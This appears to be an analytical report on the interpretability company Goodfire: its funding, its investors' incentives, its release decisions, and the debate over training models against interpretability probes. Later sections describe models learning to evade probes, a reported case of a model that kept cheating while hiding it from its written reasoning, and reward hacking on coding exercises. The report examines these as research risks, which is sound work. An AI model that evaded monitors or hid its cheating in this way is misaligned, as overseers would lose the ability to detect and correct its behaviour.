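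The best argument for SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can reveal things nobody had thought to look for. With an SAE's dictionary of features, a researcher can run a model on puzzling outputs, see which features are unusually active, and test the hypotheses they suggest. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this use even where probes are more accurate. They also note that a feature can be useful for control even when its interpretation is wrong.

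A released dictionary is most useful at the start of an investigation, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. It can save them days of work, as long as they test each label on new text. If they already know the target, a probe or a difference in average activations is a better first step.

### Which commercial claims can outsiders check?

Claims about open models are the easiest to check. Goodfire said that conditional steering made Llama much harder to jailbreak without reducing its performance. Anyone with the weights can build a similar defence and test it on public sets of harmful and harmless requests. But if that defence failed, Goodfire could fairly answer that the outsiders had picked worse features.

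Goodfire also claims to have halved hallucinations in a language model. To check that, an outsider needs the model before and after the change, the questions, and the rule for counting a hallucination. The rule matters because a model that makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, can get down to 10 false claims either by correcting half of its errors or by making only 50 claims at the same error rate. Users would care a great deal about the difference. Another lab could train its own version and count both true and false claims if it had an open model and a full recipe. Otherwise, it can only test whether the general idea works.

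The claim that Goodfire's probes make monitoring cheaper on Baseten depends on the price of the judge model they are compared with. That model reportedly cost $233 for 1,500 sessions, or about 16 cents a session, compared with 3 cents for the probes. A judge at a fifth of the price would cost about the same as the probes, and prices of AI models vary by more than a factor of five. Outsiders can calculate the cost of a cheaper judge, but they can't tell whether it would be as accurate without the sessions Goodfire used to test its probes.

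A customer can check Goodfire's figures much more easily than an outside researcher can. It could run the probes on 100 sessions in which it knows the agent cheated and 1,000 in which it knows the agent didn't. If Goodfire's figures hold for that customer's work, the probes should catch between 89 and 99 of the cheats and wrongly flag roughly 70 to 105 of the honest sessions. But the customer may not be free to share the result. Goodfire's standard pilot contract, for example, limits use of the software to internal evaluation.

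Outside researchers can eventually test Goodfire's claim about genetic variants if its predictions stay available. Geneticists keep classifying variants whose effects were unknown, so researchers can compare the predictions with later classifications. Only Rakuten can run the decisive test of its privacy filter, because that test uses private customer text.

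## How could investors push a firm toward closed tools, or toward open ones?

If Goodfire published its probes, labels and test data, outsiders could check more of its claims, but competitors could use the same files. Its investors have reasons to favor either choice. A venture fund needs Goodfire to become far more valuable, which eventually requires revenue. Customers pay more for something they can't get elsewhere, so an investor might want Goodfire to keep its weights, labels, software or know-how to itself. But free releases can attract researchers and customers, make a company's tools the standard ones, and create demand for a paid service that runs them, so an investor might instead want Goodfire to release more.

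### Who invested, and what they said they were buying

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Not announced | Lightspeed | Menlo, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper, Mythos, Bluebirds |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Menlo | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons, Metaplanet, Halcyon |
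| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital | Menlo, Lightspeed, Juniper, Wing, South Park Commons, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

The $200 million valuation comes from Contrary Research. If both valuations include the new money, shares worth $200 million in April 2025 were worth $1.1 billion less than ten months later, 5.5 times as much. Early investors made that gain on paper, apparently without Goodfire announcing any revenue.

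When Goodfire announced its seed round, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed said, "We're backing Goodfire to lead this critical layer of the AI stack." He meant software that many other products depend on. Companies can make money from such software whether it is open, like Linux, or closed, like Windows, so his statement fits either strategy.

Menlo Ventures gave more openly commercial reasons for investing. In *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Deedy Das, the partner behind the investment, predicted that AI models would be everywhere and that people would not let black boxes govern their lives. He called Goodfire more than a research lab and praised its progress in "productizing and commercializing" the understanding of models. Work-Bench, which invests in business software, had similar reasons. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025)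 wrote that Work-Bench's enterprise customers kept complaining about models they couldn't see into.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. He called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he considers critical to developing powerful AI responsibly. On that view, Goodfire's research could be worth funding even if the company gives it away.

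By the Series B, Goodfire's product had changed from a developer tool to what the company calls a "model design environment", which it uses with a few selected partners. Work-Bench expected the funding to pay for research, the next version of the product, and more partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences.

In announcements of Goodfire's funding, Lightspeed, Menlo, Amodei and Work-Bench did not say whether the company should publish its tools or keep them closed. Such announcements advertise both the investor and the company, and investors rarely use them to set conditions.

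### Ho's case for venture money, and the replies

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued for venture-backed safety companies six months before he co-founded one. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a LessWrong post, Ho (2023) wrote that a nonprofit can grow only as fast as its donors allow. He argued that a venture-backed company can grow much faster and attract people who wouldn't join a nonprofit, though it also has a high chance of failing. He guessed that companies would eventually spend a "mid to high single digit" percentage of their AI budgets on managing risk and complying with rules.

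Interpretability software was one of eleven business ideas in the post. Ho expected to sell it as a downloadable package, probably open source, with companies paying for security, support and services. Ember, Goodfire's first product, came out a year later as a hosted service. It was less open than the product the company's founder had described before it had investors, although founders change such plans for many reasons.

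The most detailed objection came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which later became one of Ember's first users. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, because the forces pulling a company towards profit are more tangible than those pulling it towards safety. He imagined a company that starts by testing the most advanced AI models because they are the most dangerous. Only a few laboratories build those models, but many businesses would pay to have ordinary models tested, so the company gradually shifts to those. At each step the founders can tell themselves that more revenue will help the mission later. They also take on investors who came for the product and staff who only want to ship it, which makes it harder to turn back.

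Another commenter replied that everyone could do better safety work without worrying about profit, but only if someone else paid for it. The commenter added that donors had too little money for the field, so the alternative might be to do the research at night after a day job. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* makes the related argument that safety founders often raise too little money too late, and then lose research time to fundraising.

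The reply about donors is a good reason to start such a company, but it doesn't answer Hobbhahn, because a company can be better than nothing and still drift from its original aims. Ho agreed with him that the business model, the culture and the choice of investors all matter.

Ho later gave a separate argument for keeping interpretability research outside the big AI companies. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he said that researchers inside a laboratory usually study its own models. He argued that an independent company can offer a third party's view and compare models of language, images, video and genomes from many developers. This is plausible, and Goodfire's list of partners supports it. But unlike a research team inside Google, Goodfire has to find its own customers, so its independence from the laboratories depends on investors and clients.

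Some of what Goodfire learns by comparing models will also come from clients' private models, so how much of that the public sees will depend on the clients as well as on Goodfire.

### What would a tenfold return take?

Suppose an investor in the Series B wants ten times its money back, and that the market values Goodfire at 20 times its annual revenue. Both multiples are assumptions. Ignoring dilution (the shrinking of an investor's share when the company issues new stock), the calculation is:

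10 × $1.25 billion = $12.5 billion

$12.5 billion ÷ 20 = $625 million a year

To bring in $625 million a year, Goodfire would need to sell about 52,000 Silico seats at $1,000 a month each, or 625 research engagements at $1 million each. Reaching that figure with Ember's 70B model would have taken about 12,700 customers running it at the usage cap day and night, which was never realistic.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

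| Return wanted | Value as a multiple of revenue | Revenue needed per year | Silico seats | Engagements at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 | $188 million | 15,600 | 188 |
| 10 times | 20 | $625 million | 52,000 | 625 |
| 10 times | 10 | $1.25 billion | 104,000 | 1,250 |

Dilution would raise these targets. If later investors bought 20% of Goodfire, for instance, the company would have to be worth $15.6 billion instead of $12.5 billion for a tenfold return.

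By Ho's estimate of the market, $625 million is ambitious but not absurd. If businesses spent 5% of their AI budgets on risk and compliance products, that would be $5 billion for every $100 billion of AI spending, and Goodfire would need an eighth of that $5 billion. But most of the money would go to things other than interpretability, such as security software and audits.

Engagements alone probably can't get Goodfire there. If each one took two researchers six months, 625 a year would take 625 researchers, and few people have the skills. Larger contracts would help, and $1 million is the bottom of Goodfire's range. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview from March 2026, Dan Balsam said that its deals "start in the seven figure range". Even so, an investor who did this arithmetic would want Goodfire to sell software that many customers can use without much help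 from its staff, though that software wouldn't have to be secret.

Goodfire's investors may also want different things. Selling the company for $2 billion would give a Series A investor, who invested at a $200 million valuation, ten times its money, but a Series B investor only 1.6 times. Menlo and B Capital invested in both rounds, so their interests are mixed. Investors often have a contractual right to get their money back first in a sale, which affects who would accept a low offer, but Goodfire's terms aren't public.

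A sale could also make the revenue calculation irrelevant. In a LessWrong discussion of the Series B (*themanxloiner's shortform*), one critic asked how investors expected to profit if Goodfire didn't sell to the companies that train the most advanced models. The critic guessed that one of those companies would eventually buy Goodfire, a route that has worked well for machine-learning startups. Such a buyer might care more about the researchers and their unpublished ideas than about revenue. Published work would help show the researchers' skill, but a method that everyone already had would add little to the price.

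### Which parts are worth protecting?

An investor who wants revenue should often prefer that Goodfire delay publishing a method rather than keep it secret permanently, unless the paper would also reveal what Goodfire plans to do next. Secrecy protects a method only until rivals work it out for themselves or something better replaces it. If a method stays useful for twelve months and rivals need five to reinvent it, keeping it secret brings five months of extra sales, and Goodfire would lose little by publishing it after that.

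A firm gains little by protecting SAE weights, because an SAE works on only one model and loses most of its commercial value when customers move to a newer one. SAEs as a technique have also dated quickly. They were the core of Ember when it launched in December 2024, but by March 2026 Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, was telling The Cognitive Revolution that they break a model's concepts into fragments. In his example, a model represents a number as a point on a spiral, and each SAE feature responds to one small patch of the spiral, while researchers want the whole shape. The main exception to the case against protecting SAE weights is an SAE for a customer's private model, which could reveal things about that model, but Goodfire probably couldn't publish it anyway.

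Feature labels are no better, since Neuronpedia has already made its own set for Goodfire's Llama SAE. Careful labels for a specialised model would be worth more, because an expert might have to check them.

The software for working with very large models should hold its value longer than an SAE. Researchers need recorded activations whether they train an SAE, fit a probe or trace the shape of a concept, so the same software can stay useful through several changes of method. Goodfire has described its system for recording activations from a trillion-parameter model, but copying it would still take another group a lot of engineering. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Ho said it was hard to overestimate the importance of good engineering skills. An investor would have more reason to object if Goodfire gave this software away than if it released another SAE.

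A startup's know-how is its most valuable asset and the easiest to lose. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that AI companies have secrets worth tens of millions of dollars that someone could explain in three sentences. A paper on a new training method might contain several such secrets. Labenz asked whether Goodfire could patent its techniques, which would let it publish them and still charge for their use. Balsam answered by describing Goodfire's work with individual clients and didn't say whether it seeks patents.

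McGrath was more direct about commercial motives. Goodfire has been developing what it calls intentional design, which uses interpretability to guide what a model learns during training. He said the company was being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist" about that work, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. Coming from a senior employee, this is good evidence that Goodfire sometimes holds research back for commercial reasons. But he didn't mention investors, and a company funded by customer fees could make the same choice.

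Customers can copy a method too. In the discussion under *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath called the leading AI laboratories "terrible customers". There are so few of them, and each would want exclusive rights so strongly, that Goodfire would have close to a single buyer. A deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile, which would give the laboratory a strong reason to do the work itself. Goodfire would also find it hard to build the technique into the laboratory's training software without revealing how it works.

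McGrath's reasoning resembles the drift Hobbhahn described. He also admitted that a good alignment technique is worthless unless someone uses it "when it counts", and that he hadn't worked out how that would happen. When Goodfire announced its Series A a year earlier, it planned "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". The company may have changed its plans, or it may have meant research projects rather than sales. McGrath still left room to sell monitoring tools to the laboratories. Ordinary commercial reasons can keep a safety company away from the most dangerous models even if no investor asks it to stay away.

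### What can a free release earn?

Free releases probably help most with hiring. Interpretability researchers make their reputations by publishing, and many would hesitate to join a company that stopped them. Investors care about this because they are paying largely for the team. In its Series A announcement, Goodfire said its researchers had written three of the field's most-cited papers, and Menlo Ventures listed the staff's past discoveries. However, most of this benefit comes from publishing papers, because a researcher gets credit for a discovery whether or not the employer also releases the labels and the software for running it on a huge model.

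Publicity also brings in customers. Labenz says that a couple of Goodfire's early customers found the company through its founders' first appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, in August 2024, months before there was anything to download. Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1 were useful publicity too. Goodfire released them on 15 April 2025, and two days later Menlo Ventures cited the company's work on R1 as a reason for investing, calling Goodfire the only lab able to interpret the model. Goodfire had also given away the SAEs behind Ember that January, which evidently didn't deter Lightspeed, Menlo and Work-Bench, since all three put in more money in April.

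A more ambitious argument for open tools is that they could become a standard. Contrary Research lists as one of Goodfire's main risks that the leading laboratories often have the resources to build their own interpretability tools. That gives Goodfire a reason to build a community around its tools, since a laboratory can easily bypass a closed product but has less reason to replace tools that everyone already uses. But a laboratory may never pay for a free standard, so Goodfire would need to sell something alongside it, such as support or a hosted version. It would also need to keep its tools up to date as models change. It has not updated its Llama SAEs since January 2025, so they are unlikely to become a standard.

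Some evidence suggests that a company can release SAEs for free and still sell hosting. Contrary Research reported in August 2025, more than half a year after Goodfire released the SAEs, that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. The report gives no starting figure, so the service may still have been small. One weakness of this approach is that anyone can host the SAEs once their weights are public, as Neuronpedia does for free. Even if every free user had paid, a service that could earn at most about $4,100 a month per customer would have contributed little towards $625 million a year.

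A company like Goodfire has a good commercial case for releasing papers, demonstrations and older weights, and a weaker one for releasing current software and unpublished training methods. An investor who wanted only the largest return could support releasing the first group and withholding the second. An investor's influence is therefore hard to detect, because a company might also choose a mix of free and closed tools without any pressure.

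Venture money can also pay for releases that no customer would fund. With $150 million in the bank, Goodfire can pay researchers to spend months on a public paper. The pressure to cut such work should increase as the money runs down or when the company next has to sell investors shares at a higher price.

### Could the charter or Anthropic change the incentives?

In his 2023 post, Ho recommended that safety startups become public benefit corporations, as Goodfire did. He thought a stronger safety structure might be better in principle, but expected it to scare off investors after the crisis at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had dismissed its chief executive the month before. He also thought companies that posed little catastrophic risk would gain little from a stronger structure. He therefore favored the public benefit corporation partly because investors would accept it. Salesforce Ventures'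 *AI Needs Interpretability* describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, so at least this investor knew the legal form of the company it was funding.

Under the charter, Goodfire's directors could defend either publishing a method or selling it, since sales would pay for more research. The charter would probably matter most in close cases, such as an old SAE that earns almost nothing but would take an engineer a week to clean up for release.

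Balsam also told The Cognitive Revolution that if Goodfire solved alignment, it would not keep the answer to itself for profit. That promise isn't binding. It also concerns an extreme case, so it doesn't help much in predicting what Goodfire would do with a smaller advance, such as a method that halves a model's errors.

Anthropic is an unusual investor because it is also an AI laboratory with its own interpretability team. A fund profits only if Goodfire's shares rise in value, while Anthropic could gain far more from a technique that made its own models safer. Anthropic would benefit if Goodfire published such a technique, so its interests may favour openness more than Menlo's do. But publication would also help Anthropic's competitors, so private access would be commercially better for Anthropic, and buying Goodfire might be too.

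An investor could also make a company more closed without asking for anything, because its stake may worry other customers. For example, Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so a rival laboratory that lets Goodfire study an unreleased model would want to be sure that nothing reached Anthropic. Goodfire could reassure the laboratory with strict confidentiality, which would mean publishing less about that model.

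Anthropic's influence on Goodfire is unknown. It took part in a $50 million round that Menlo led, but the size of its share isn't public. Menlo first backed Goodfire at the seed stage through the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs with Anthropic. When Sequoia Capital asked Ho how Goodfire works with Anthropic, he talked about their shared belief that interpretability must advance before AI becomes much more powerful, but didn't describe any joint projects. Goodfire didn't name Anthropic among its Series B investors, although its list ends with "and others".

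### What is known about investors' influence

Investors have had direct contact with the people who set Goodfire's strategy. Das says in Menlo Ventures' announcement that the investment gave him his first board seat. Directors normally approve budgets and major deals, so he can question an expensive free release or a decision to close a service. Work-Bench had known Ho for years and had backed his previous company. It says that in Goodfire's earliest days, Ho and a member of Work-Bench's team sketched ideas and debated the future of interpretability and AI agents.

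Those conversations are private, and no term sheet (the document that sets out an investor's conditions) or record of a board meeting appears to be public for any of the three rounds. In the available public statements, no investor or founder says that an investor asked Goodfire to withhold or release a particular tool. Any claim that investors pushed Goodfire towards closed tools, or encouraged its free releases, is therefore an inference from their incentives.

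Former employees could explain some of this, but some may not be free to talk. The critic under *themanxloiner's shortform* wrote that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and in some cases to keep the agreements secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details there, but said that Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer includes such agreements. He didn't say whether the company had released earlier signers from theirs.

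## What reasons other than money are given for withholding?

Goodfire may have reasons besides its investors' interests to keep things closed. It removed some features to prevent misuse, and it works with customers who have confidential information of their own. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, thinks some training methods could be dangerous to publish before anyone understands them. Each reason explains only some of what Goodfire withholds.

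### Harmful features

When Goodfire launched Ember, it promoted steering as a way for safety researchers to find a model's weaknesses. It filtered Ember because people who want to exploit those weaknesses could use the same tool. Goodfire says most of the removed features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, because the chat logs used to train the SAEs contained such text. The filter therefore removed mainly features related to unpleasant writing, and far fewer related to dangerous knowledge.

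Goodfire also filtered the downloadable SAEs, though it is unclear whether it used the same filter as on Ember. The weights file for the 70B model is 4.3 GB, the size of a complete dictionary. Without the 3.5% of features that Goodfire removed on Ember, it would be about 4.1 GB, so Goodfire probably either replaced the unwanted features with zeros or removed fewer of them. Anyone with the file could check by counting the columns that contain only zeros. About 2,300 would suggest that both versions had the same filter.

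Filtering features out of a downloadable SAE does little to prevent misuse. On Ember, Goodfire ran the model, could block requests, and would have shared the blame for a harmful answer. Someone who uses the downloaded SAE also has a copy of Llama and can change its behaviour by ordinary means without the SAE. Goodfire seems to accept this, since it wrote that releasing SAEs for the leading open models doesn't meaningfully affect the risks. The filter mostly hinders safety researchers who want the missing features. It is unclear how many have asked for them or what they received.

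Misuse is also a poor explanation for the end of the Ember API, because Goodfire left the SAEs online, where users face no checks on their prompts or the model's answers.

The risk of misuse is a better reason for restricting Silico. Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that customers who want to use Silico for anything related to cyberattacks or cyberdefence have to talk to Goodfire first. He generally favours open-weight models, partly because many startups can't get into the big laboratories' cyberdefence programmes and need some way to protect themselves. But he considers Silico a different class of risk because it gives AI agents access to clusters of GPUs.

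Balsam also declined to explain how all of Silico's safeguards work, because that would make them easier to get around. This is normal in computer security. Goodfire could still publish its rules on which projects it allows, and how many it turns away, without helping anyone evade a monitor. Balsam says the hard part is deciding when to apply the safeguards without blocking legitimate science, and outsiders could help with that if they knew the rules.

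### Customers' secrets

Balsam said in March 2026 that Goodfire works with organisations in the life sciences, financial services and government. Such customers often can't let a supplier publish everything it learns. Hospitals must legally protect patients' records, and publishing the weak points of a bank's fraud model would help fraudsters.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some parts of a project than others. Suppose Goodfire trained an SAE on a hospital's model. A database of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, like the one Goodfire released for DeepSeek R1, would contain patients' notes. Recorded activations may be almost as sensitive, because people can sometimes reconstruct the text that produced them. Feature labels could include a name or a rare diagnosis. The SAE's weights would reveal less about the patients, and the training code might reveal nothing.

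Confidentiality doesn't always prevent a firm from publishing its work. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the model Goodfire studied with Prima Mente, the Alzheimer's partner, was basing its predictions on the length of DNA fragments circulating outside cells. Goodfire could report that without releasing anyone's medical data, and a laboratory with its own samples can test it. The training data for Rakuten's privacy filter were synthetic, so publishing them shouldn't expose any customers, though Rakuten might still object if they showed how its systems work.

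Some confidentiality is only temporary. A drug company may ask Goodfire to keep a finding quiet until the company has applied for a patent, because in Europe an inventor who publishes first usually loses the right to one. After that, the company has less reason to object to publication.

Goodfire keeps the rights to its own tools, so confidentiality doesn't explain why it withholds general-purpose software, such as its system for recording activations from very large models. A firm also has some choice about how much secrecy it accepts, since it can ask for the right to publish, as academic groups often do when they work with companies, and perhaps charge less in return. Arc evidently wanted its results published, while the robotics team that Goodfire helped hasn't let its name appear.

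### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath worries about publishing work on intentional design. He explains the idea in Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from around the time of the February 2026 funding round. Ordinary training calculates a change to the model's weights that would make it do better on an example, then makes the whole change. McGrath wants to inspect the change first and accept only part of it.

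In his example, a model trains on text that does arithmetic in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ (wᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ and wᵢ are the feature's strength and direction, and g is the direction in which the example pushes the activations. A high score means the example would strengthen the feature. Another AI model could use the labels of the high-scoring features to keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech.

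McGrath says that subtracting the directions for pirate speech from each training change fails, because the training text still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns to do it another way. He calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation behind each change. Goodfire looks for methods that remove the reason to learn the unwanted behaviour.

Inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed, is a simple example. If a model's instructions forbid cheating on coding exercises but it can get good marks by cheating, it learns that ignoring instructions is rewarded. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions to allow cheating on the exercise, so the model can cheat without learning to disobey.

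McGrath writes that there are algorithms for accepting only part of a change, but doesn't describe them. They are the most important thing the essay leaves out, because the safety of the approach depends on how they work.

### Could the model learn to hide?

Critics worry that intentional design is a form of what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects deception, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't recognise, and the second may be easier. In that case, the developers would have a deceptive model and a probe that doesn't detect the deception.

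OpenAI found something similar when it penalised a model for written reasoning that showed it planning to cheat. Nathan Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that cheating became less common at first, then came back, but the model no longer wrote about it.

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter said that choosing parts of a change is structurally different from penalising a bad thought, but wasn't sure this was enough. Another replied that it would help only if Goodfire could identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, the pressure to learn the bad behaviour would move into the parts that nobody understands.

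This is a strong objection to the pirate example. SAEs leave some of a model's activations unexplained, their labels are often guesses, and McGrath himself calls the calculation "somewhat hacky". If the labelled features account for 80% of the push towards pirate speech, the other 20% still gets through at each of the many training steps. The objection is weaker against methods like inoculation prompting, which don't need a complete list of features because they reduce the pressure itself.

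Goodfire's best evidence comes from a different experiment, on hallucinations. Its researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 use web search to check a model's statements, then used the results to train a probe that detects false statements. Goodfire used the probe to reward the model for avoiding hallucinations. This was much cheaper than getting the rewards directly from Gemini, which McGrath says would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

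Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model to make cheating harder. The model in training wrote an answer, the frozen copy read it, and the probe looked only at the copy's activations. The model in training could therefore change its score only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations. It also received only the score, not how the probe had calculated it.

Goodfire says this held up over billions of tokens of training. When the researchers trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe. The probe also kept working on the trained model's own activations, though the method didn't require this. McGrath also said the trained model made as many factual claims as before and did about as well on standard tests, so it apparently hadn't just learned to say "I don't know".

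But much of the improvement came from a separate step in which Goodfire interrupted the model whenever the probe fired and made it check its answer, so the evidence for the training method is weaker than the total reduction in hallucinations suggests. A few days later, FAR AI, another safety research group, published a study of similar methods and found that some setups did teach models to hide from the probe, especially when the training used the probe's inner workings to calculate each change to the model.

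Hallucinations also suit these methods unusually well because researchers can check a model's claims against the facts. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the probe catches 80. After training, the model makes 50 false claims. If the probe catches 40, it works as well as before. If it catches only 10, the model has probably learned to evade it. Researchers have no comparable way to look up how many cases of deception a probe missed. Balsam says he wouldn't use these methods to reduce deception at the current level of understanding, and that for some properties it may never be wise to use them.

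### Keeping some tools for testing

A related concern is that developers may need interpretability to check finished models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed using it as a final test, but developers would learn little from that test if the model had already been trained on it.

McGrath suggests using different tools for training and for testing before release. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they run at every step. For a test before release, a developer can use much slower and more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model. He admits that the tools may share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one kind might evade the other too. He also says that any solution would need extensive testing before a laboratory used it on a frontier model.

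*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a LessWrong post whose author evidently works at Google DeepMind, defends the research. Developers already train models on their behaviour, which is also an imperfect sign of what developers want, and the author sees no basic reason to treat a model's internals differently. The author also doesn't trust any existing lie detector, so interpretability may not yet be much use as a final test of a trained model. The author is more cautious about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, which could teach the model to become unreadable to any probe.

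A commenter replied that the real issue is keeping at least one detector that the model hasn't been trained against. The commenter expects laboratories to adopt any useful method unless somebody proves that it teaches models to hide, but thinks laboratories should have to show that it doesn't. The author answered that other kinds of probe may still work if one breaks, and that outsiders could easily test for hiding even if Goodfire never did. Outsiders would need to know what the method is to run that test.

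### Is this how Goodfire makes its money?

In the LessWrong thread started by themanxloiner, the argument about safety turned to what Goodfire sells. One critic said Goodfire's "whole value proposition" was measuring misalignment with interpretability and then training against the measurement. Another commenter thought this was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath replied, "Your sense is correct."

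The critic wasn't convinced, because McGrath's essay seemed to make intentional design central to the company's philosophy. Several people who had worked with Goodfire or knew its staff had also told the critic that intentional design was "quite crucial to their bottom line and sales pitches". The other commenter replied that every project they had seen with a real customer involved something other than intentional design.

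McGrath is better placed to know than the critic's unnamed sources, though he also has an interest in the answer. The published projects mostly support his account. Rakuten bought a privacy filter, and the work with Arc and Prima Mente was about learning from scientific models. But Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution soon afterwards that Goodfire also adapts models for customers, mostly with ordinary training methods, and wants to use intentional design for more of this work over time. The critic's sources may have heard a sales pitch for that future work, while McGrath was describing the business at the time.

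McGrath also said in the thread that he would endorse using these methods on a frontier model only if there were a strong solution to the testing problem. The critic said this substantially changed their view, because they had assumed that Goodfire planned to sell the methods to the leading labs almost immediately. The critic still didn't trust Goodfire to study the risks itself, because of its commercial focus and its past non-disparagement agreements.

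### The rumours and the denial

Some critics suspected that Goodfire was withholding more than a few training methods. When Silico launched, The Cognitive Revolution mentioned "internet rumors about hidden research agendas" at the company. Balsam raised the subject himself, as he had the impression that critics thought Goodfire was secretly working on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. "We are not secretly doing RSI in the back room," he said, adding that Goodfire had published nearly all of its research.

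McGrath had similarly written in his essay that he didn't want to create superintelligence in this way and that Goodfire wasn't trying to. No public evidence contradicts these statements, but outsiders can't confirm the denial either, because published papers can't rule out unpublished projects.

Labenz says in his introduction that Balsam stated plainly that there were no hidden agendas, but Balsam's denial is also narrower than that. He ruled out one kind of secret project and said "nearly all", so Goodfire could still be withholding the training methods that McGrath had been cagey about a few months earlier. Balsam and McGrath could both be right, because Balsam says only a small part of Goodfire's research effort goes into steering training.

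People who worry that Goodfire is speeding up AI development can point to Silico, which the company sells openly, without alleging a secret project. Balsam says he wants to accelerate meaningful research as quickly as possible, though he also signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI progress. Whether Silico helps safety more than capabilities depends on who uses it and for what, and Goodfire could publish figures on both without revealing any methods.

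### Would publication reduce the risk?

McGrath's safety argument for secrecy is that researchers should leave themselves "a line of retreat". If Goodfire publishes every step of a promising method and then finds at the last step that it is dangerous, it can't take the earlier steps back, and another developer might use them without waiting for the last result. McGrath expected some listeners to roll their eyes at this because he also gave commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell which reason matters more just from seeing that a method is unpublished.

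The argument for withholding is strongest for a recipe that works on the largest models. Balsam says Goodfire has made reward-shaping methods work on models with up to a trillion parameters. Publishing the recipe could save a careless laboratory a lot of experimentation. The argument is weaker for the basic ideas, because McGrath's essay names several published techniques that inspired intentional design, and a laboratory that wanted to train on its model's internals could start from those.

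Goodfire has already published some of this research. Balsam says its hallucination paper includes everything the team did and is "a bit of a recipe". By the time Silico launched, Goodfire had also published Predictive Data Debugging, a method for predicting what a dataset will teach a model from the features the data activate. Its researchers found that removing the problematic data and changing the rewards had roughly the same benefits and unintended damage. A company that only wanted to advertise its training methods might have left out this finding.

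With the full recipe and a small open model, outsiders could run the method, then train new probes and see whether they still detected the behaviour. They could also try the method on a model with a known hidden objective, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, and check whether investigators found the objective less often afterwards. McGrath says he would want tests like these before anyone used intentional design on a frontier model. He would have a stronger case for using it if people outside Goodfire ran the tests.

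Publishing work on small models and behaviour that researchers can check independently probably reduces the risk, because it adds little to what a laboratory could work out itself and lets many more people look for failures. It would be safer to give a few outside testers the details of methods aimed at deception in the largest models before publishing them. Goodfire could publish its failures sooner in either case. OpenAI's paper on hidden cheating was useful because it warned other developers about a mistake they might have made themselves, and a list of the setups that taught Goodfire's models to fool a probe would be useful for the same reason.

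## Does the record show investor pressure at work?

If investors pushed Goodfire towards closed tools, access should have narrowed after it raised money, and organisations that study models without having to sell interpretability should be more open than Goodfire. The first prediction can be compared with the dates of Goodfire's funding and changes in access, and the second with the releases of large laboratories and non-profits.

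### Funding and access, in order

The dates of the Llama SAEs, the Series A and the Series B come from the list of posts on Goodfire's blog.

| Date | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed, $7 million | Nothing to download yet |
| 23 December 2024 | | Ember API opens, with a promise to release its SAEs |
| 10 January 2025 | | SAEs for two Llama models |
| 15 April 2025 | | SAEs for DeepSeek R1 |
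| 17 April 2025 | Series A, $50 million | Ember to grow "in partnership with customers" |
| May to August 2025 | | SAEs for image, DNA and language models; SPD code |
| 5 February 2026 | Series B, $150 million | Ember API deprecated the same month |
| 30 April 2026 | | Silico opens to applicants |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI explores buying Goodfire | Silico on sale at $1,000 a seat |
| 15 October 2026 | | Cammarata's essay on neurons |
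| 16 November 2026 | | Agreement to work inside OpenAI |

Access clearly narrowed after only one of the three funding rounds. After the seed round, Goodfire opened Ember and released its SAEs 18 days after promising to. Goodfire said in its announcement that it wanted to accelerate interpretability research. It also referred readers to Ember's software for documentation and example notebooks, so the free files advertised the paid service.

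The evidence from the Series A is mixed. In the month of the round, Goodfire added a note to Ember's launch post that called the two-model API an "early application" and a "demo use case". In the funding announcement, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, who was joining the board, talked about helping "enterprises" control their AI systems. This is probably the best circumstantial evidence that investors influenced the change, and it dates from ten months before the API closed. But in the four months after the round, Goodfire released three more SAEs and the SPD code.

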